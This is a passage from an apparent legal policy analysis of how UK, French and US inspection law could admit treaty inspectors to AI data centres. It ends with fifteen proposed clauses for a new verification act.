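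Foreign inspectors are not allowed to use most regulators' powers, though the chemical weapons statutes show how to admit them. Governments will care most about the risk of espionage. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from joining a challenge inspection team, and the accusing state can send only an observer. Under the part of the implementing Act in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the US president can object to an individual inspector on national security grounds, and no court may review the objection.

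Those precautions would be awkward in an AI treaty between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want each country to be able to verify the other's compliance independently. If their draft adopted the Convention's nationality rule, a team investigating an American accusation against China could not include American or Chinese nationals, who make up a large share of the people qualified to examine a training cluster. Without the rule, each government would have to let the other's engineers into its most valuable laboratories.

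The last premise, that the regulator may act for the state, is plausible for a telecoms regulator that takes ministerial directions but doubtful for an independent data protection regulator. For the chemical inspections, Britain and the United States both use government departments rather than independent regulators. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads, hosts and escorts inspections at most private plants under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* (2006).

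Congress went further and banned staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency, OSHA, from accompanying treaty inspectors, probably because plant owners feared being fined for a leaking drum or a missing guardrail that an escort happened to notice. AI developers would have the same fear about a data protection official. A rule against using what the escort sees could also protect companies from unrelated penalties, but a company would have to trust the regulator to follow it, whereas it can easily check who is in the room.

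The argument therefore fails because of the purpose of the powers, their treatment of foreign inspectors and, in Britain at least, their speed. A legislature can correct all these defects, but it would still have to decide how much of the regulators' law to keep.

### Three ways to use the regulators' law

Writers on AI treaties seem to have paid little attention to which domestic law would let inspectors in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, as a precedent because it provided for 18 inspections a year to count specific hardware. The treaty is a precedent for limited, structured visits, but its inspectors went to military bases, where the government that had signed the treaty also controlled access.

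Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with domestic regulation. Auditors would receive anonymised reports of how the largest data centres were being used, and regulators might later inspect the sites to verify the reports and check the chips for tampering. An international agency would harmonise and monitor these domestic regimes. A company that refused to take part could lose permission to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This would give regulators considerable influence over companies still buying chips, but much less over one that already had enough for the training run it wanted to hide.

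#### Using existing powers as they stand

Existing powers are attractive because officials could use them immediately. Regulators have trained staff, standard forms and some experience of dealing with the companies' lawyers. They may also come across useful evidence in their ordinary work. Cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, and Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from indicators such as power and network use. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

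However, this approach fails when a power does not cover the purpose of the inspection. None of the data protection and telecoms powers considered here that would let officials into a data centre covers treaty inspections. A regulator that used a privacy or security complaint as a pretext could lose in court, and companies might then cooperate less in its ordinary cases. Even if the visit were lawful, limits on sharing information could prevent the regulator from giving its findings to the treaty inspectorate.

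Inspecting by consent avoids these problems for a while. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models by agreement with developers, without a statutory mandate. Ansari notes that this approach leaves open how anyone would verify compliance if companies contested it. A treaty could begin with voluntary visits to cooperative companies, but its members would learn less about the companies that most concerned them.

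#### Copying their drafting into a new act

A new act can state the right purpose while borrowing phrases that officials and judges already understand. The regulators' statutes cover testing computers and watching them run particularly well. The chemical weapons statutes cover this much less, because their inspectors mainly examine tanks, pipes and paper records.

The UK Parliament has also modelled one inspection power on another. In 1991 it gave ministers power to authorise entry by foreign inspectors under a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and five years later it used much the same form of authorisation for chemical weapons inspections.

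One argument against copying the powers into a new act is that legislation is slow. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has already taken more than a year. A government that ratified an AI treaty before drafting the act could be unable to meet its treaty obligations for that long.

Copying Schedule 15 whole would also import rules suited to data protection, including its seven-day notice, its restriction to equipment used for personal data and its delay for academic work. A safer approach would be to start from the chemical weapons statutes, which already deal with foreign inspectors and treaty deadlines, and add the regulators' provisions on computers.

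#### Making the regulator host and escort

In this arrangement, a government department or a judge authorises the entry, the treaty inspectors carry out the inspection, and the regulator provides their escorts. The regulator needs no new power of entry. Its staff know the industry and may already know the site manager.

Treaty inspections might add only modestly to a regulator's workload. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a British government guide to inspections, describes the usual escort as two civil servants and one technical adviser from a defence laboratory. Ofcom could probably spare an engineer for a few days a year, though permanent monitoring of several data centres would need dedicated staff.

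The American ban on environmental and safety officials is the best argument against this arrangement. Dividing the work between bodies could also cause confusion. If the operator locks a door, the regulator's escort must know in advance whether to call the police, the minister or a judge.

Britain would probably do best with a new act under which a department holds the power and leads the visit, and Ofcom lends technical staff. In the United States, BIS is a more obvious candidate, because it hosts the chemical inspections and administers the export controls on AI chips. It already has some knowledge of where chips go. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export and require a licence. A private company can't solve that problem by consenting to an inspection, but BIS could deal with it.

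### A visit to a leased 120 MW data centre

Suppose a treaty inspectorate draws a 120 MW data centre at random for a routine visit. A property company owns the building and runs the power and cooling. An AI developer leases the server halls and owns the chips. The inspectorate's notice reaches the national government at 6 p.m. on a Monday. If the treaty used the 120-hour notice period that applies to most chemical plants, inspectors could arrive at 6 p.m. on Saturday. With 24 hours' notice, they could arrive at 6 p.m. on Tuesday.

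If all 120 MW reached the servers, the site could run about 96,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁴, the draft treaty's limit on training runs, in a little over seven hours. The company could complete 16 runs of that size in 120 hours, or three in 24 hours. Real jobs might use so many chips less efficiently, but even at half the speed, a forbidden run would fit within the notice period. No notice period that gives a foreign team time to travel would prevent this, so the inspectors would depend on records that the operator couldn't delete before the team arrived.

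#### If the companies consent

Nobody who has consent to enter needs a power of entry in any of the three countries. British practice for chemical plants shows how a treaty inspection might go. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the national authority telephones the company as soon as it receives the inspectorate's notice. It meets the inspectors at an airport, checks their equipment against an approved list, and must get them to the plant within 12 hours of landing. The site's staff then brief them for no more than three hours.

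The visit could meet a 24-hour deadline if the inspectorate's team was ready to travel. But the government would need consent from both the property company, which can open the front door and show the electricity meters, and the developer, which controls the server halls and the passwords. Either could withdraw its consent during the visit. Without a statute, the inspectors would also have no immunity, and any instruments they left behind would have no protection.

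#### If a company refuses

No British, French or American law gives inspectors a right to enter the site for an AI treaty inspection, so a refusal would end the visit. The table also shows what would happen if each country had copied an existing procedure into an AI act and made random selection a sufficient reason for entry.

| Law applied after a refusal | Earliest entry | Can it meet 24 hours? | Can it meet 120 hours? |
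|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law in all three countries | Never, for treaty purposes | No | No |
| UK: Schedule 15, normal procedure | After 168 hours and a court application | No | No |
| UK: Schedule 15, with notice waived | When a judge issues a warrant | Possibly | Probably |
| UK: Chemical Weapons Act | When the team arrives | Yes | Yes |
| France: data protection inspection, approved in advance | When the team arrives, between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. | Yes, if a judge is available | Yes |
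| US: chemical weapons Act of 1998 | When a judge issues a warrant | Possibly | Probably |

In the UK, the normal procedure under Schedule 15 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* requires seven days' notice. If officials sent a letter demanding access on a Monday evening, the notice would not expire until the following Monday, but the treaty team could arrive on Saturday. Officials would also have to go to court if the company refused. An act modelled on the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* would avoid this delay, because a minister's authorisation would be enough. The minister could also extend the authorised area during the visit if the inspectors found a second data hall.

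In France, officials might first look to the EU's AI Office. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, the Office is solely responsible for the systems it supervises, so a French authority couldn't open an AI Act case against a chatbot that the developer had built on its own model. The Office may enter the premises of the "operator", which artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that only leases out a building is none of these. The Office could argue that the leased halls are the developer's premises, but even then it could enter only for the purposes of the AI Act.

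How long a French judge would take under Article 75a is hard to predict. In the older competition cases, the judge approved the Roquette search the same day, while Hoechst kept inspectors out for 72 days. A French AI act would do better to follow France's data protection rule on advance approval.

In the United States, an act copied from the chemical weapons law would require the government to notify the owner and the occupier in writing within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. Both companies would normally know about the visit by midnight on Monday, and the government would then ask for consent. The property company's consent alone probably wouldn't be enough, even though the 1998 Act refers to the consent of the owner "or" the operator, occupant or agent in charge. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord couldn't consent to a police search of a tenant's house, and a court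 would probably protect a developer's locked server halls in a similar way.

If the developer refused, officials might have a warrant by Tuesday afternoon, provided they had prepared most of the paperwork beforehand. A Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agent would have to accompany the inspectors. The Act, as published on govinfo, makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse an authorised inspection. This prohibition presumably applies only once the government has a warrant, because the Act also lets companies withhold consent.

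Of the three existing court procedures, only the American one is designed for random selection, but it still gives the developer most of a night to delete its logs.

### Clauses for a new act

The following clauses would close the gaps. Their details would vary between countries, particularly on warrants.

1. *Purpose.* The act should allow entry to check compliance with the treaty, including later changes that the legislature has accepted. Officials should not have to find a privacy or security reason for the visit.

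2. *Sites and people.* Inspectors need access to declared clusters wherever they are, including leased halls and a developer's own buildings. The duty to let them in should bind the property company, the tenant and anyone else who controls a key or password. A separate provision should cover undeclared sites, including factories and vehicles.

3. *Selection.* The act should accept a random draw from the chip register as a sufficient reason for a routine visit. It should limit how often inspectors may come, unless the site is under continuous monitoring.

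4. *Preservation of evidence.* Operators of large clusters should keep training logs for a fixed period in a form they can't alter, since an order that arrives with the notice may be too late. Once inspectors arrive, officials should be able to suspend remote access to the logs without switching off the chips.

5. *Authorisation.* Where the constitution or human rights law calls for a judge, officials should be able to get the warrant before they notify the companies. The act should set a deadline in hours and require a judge to be on call. A state that prefers a minister's authorisation should offer prompt review by a court.

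6. *Foreign inspectors.* Each authorisation should name the inspectors and give them the rights in the treaty. The government may need to object to individuals, but it should have to do so when the inspectorate first proposes them. An objection on the morning of a visit would be an easy way to delay it.

7. *What inspectors may do.* In the chemical treaty, inspectors have unimpeded access to the site and choose which items to examine, according to Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They may also interview staff. An AI act should add the power to read serial numbers, test equipment, calculate a hash of a model's weights and repeat part of a declared training run.

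8. *Instruments.* If the treaty provides for cameras or meters, the act should let inspectors install and maintain them and make interference an offence. The host should be able to examine each device before it enters and after it leaves.

9. *Searches at the exit.* Under the Convention's rules for challenge inspections, inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, but not the people or their private cars. A model's weights can fit on a drive in somebody's pocket, so an AI act would need a power to search people too, with safeguards against using it to harass staff.

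10. *Secrets.* Inspectors should not remove model weights. A company that covers a rack should have to show by some other means that the rack is irrelevant to the inspection.

11. *The escort.* A named department should lead the visit and have a duty to get the inspectors to the site on time. It may borrow engineers from a regulator, but they should take no part in that regulator's cases against the company.

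12. *Refusal.* Police should be able to help inspectors enter. Fines need to be large enough to matter to a company that may be hiding a very valuable model, and managers who knowingly destroy evidence should risk prison.

13. *Review.* Companies should be able to challenge a visit promptly, even if the inspectors found nothing. For continuous monitoring, the government should have to renew the authorisation at regular intervals, and the company should be able to contest each renewal.

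14. *Findings.* The act should list the facts that officials may send to the inspectorate, such as chip counts and the size of training runs, despite restrictions in other statutes. It should bar domestic regulators from using what the escort saw, except in cases of serious crime.

15. *National security.* The government should be able to protect military secrets through managed access. It should not have a general right to cancel an inspection, and if it limits access it should have to offer the inspectors another way to settle the question.
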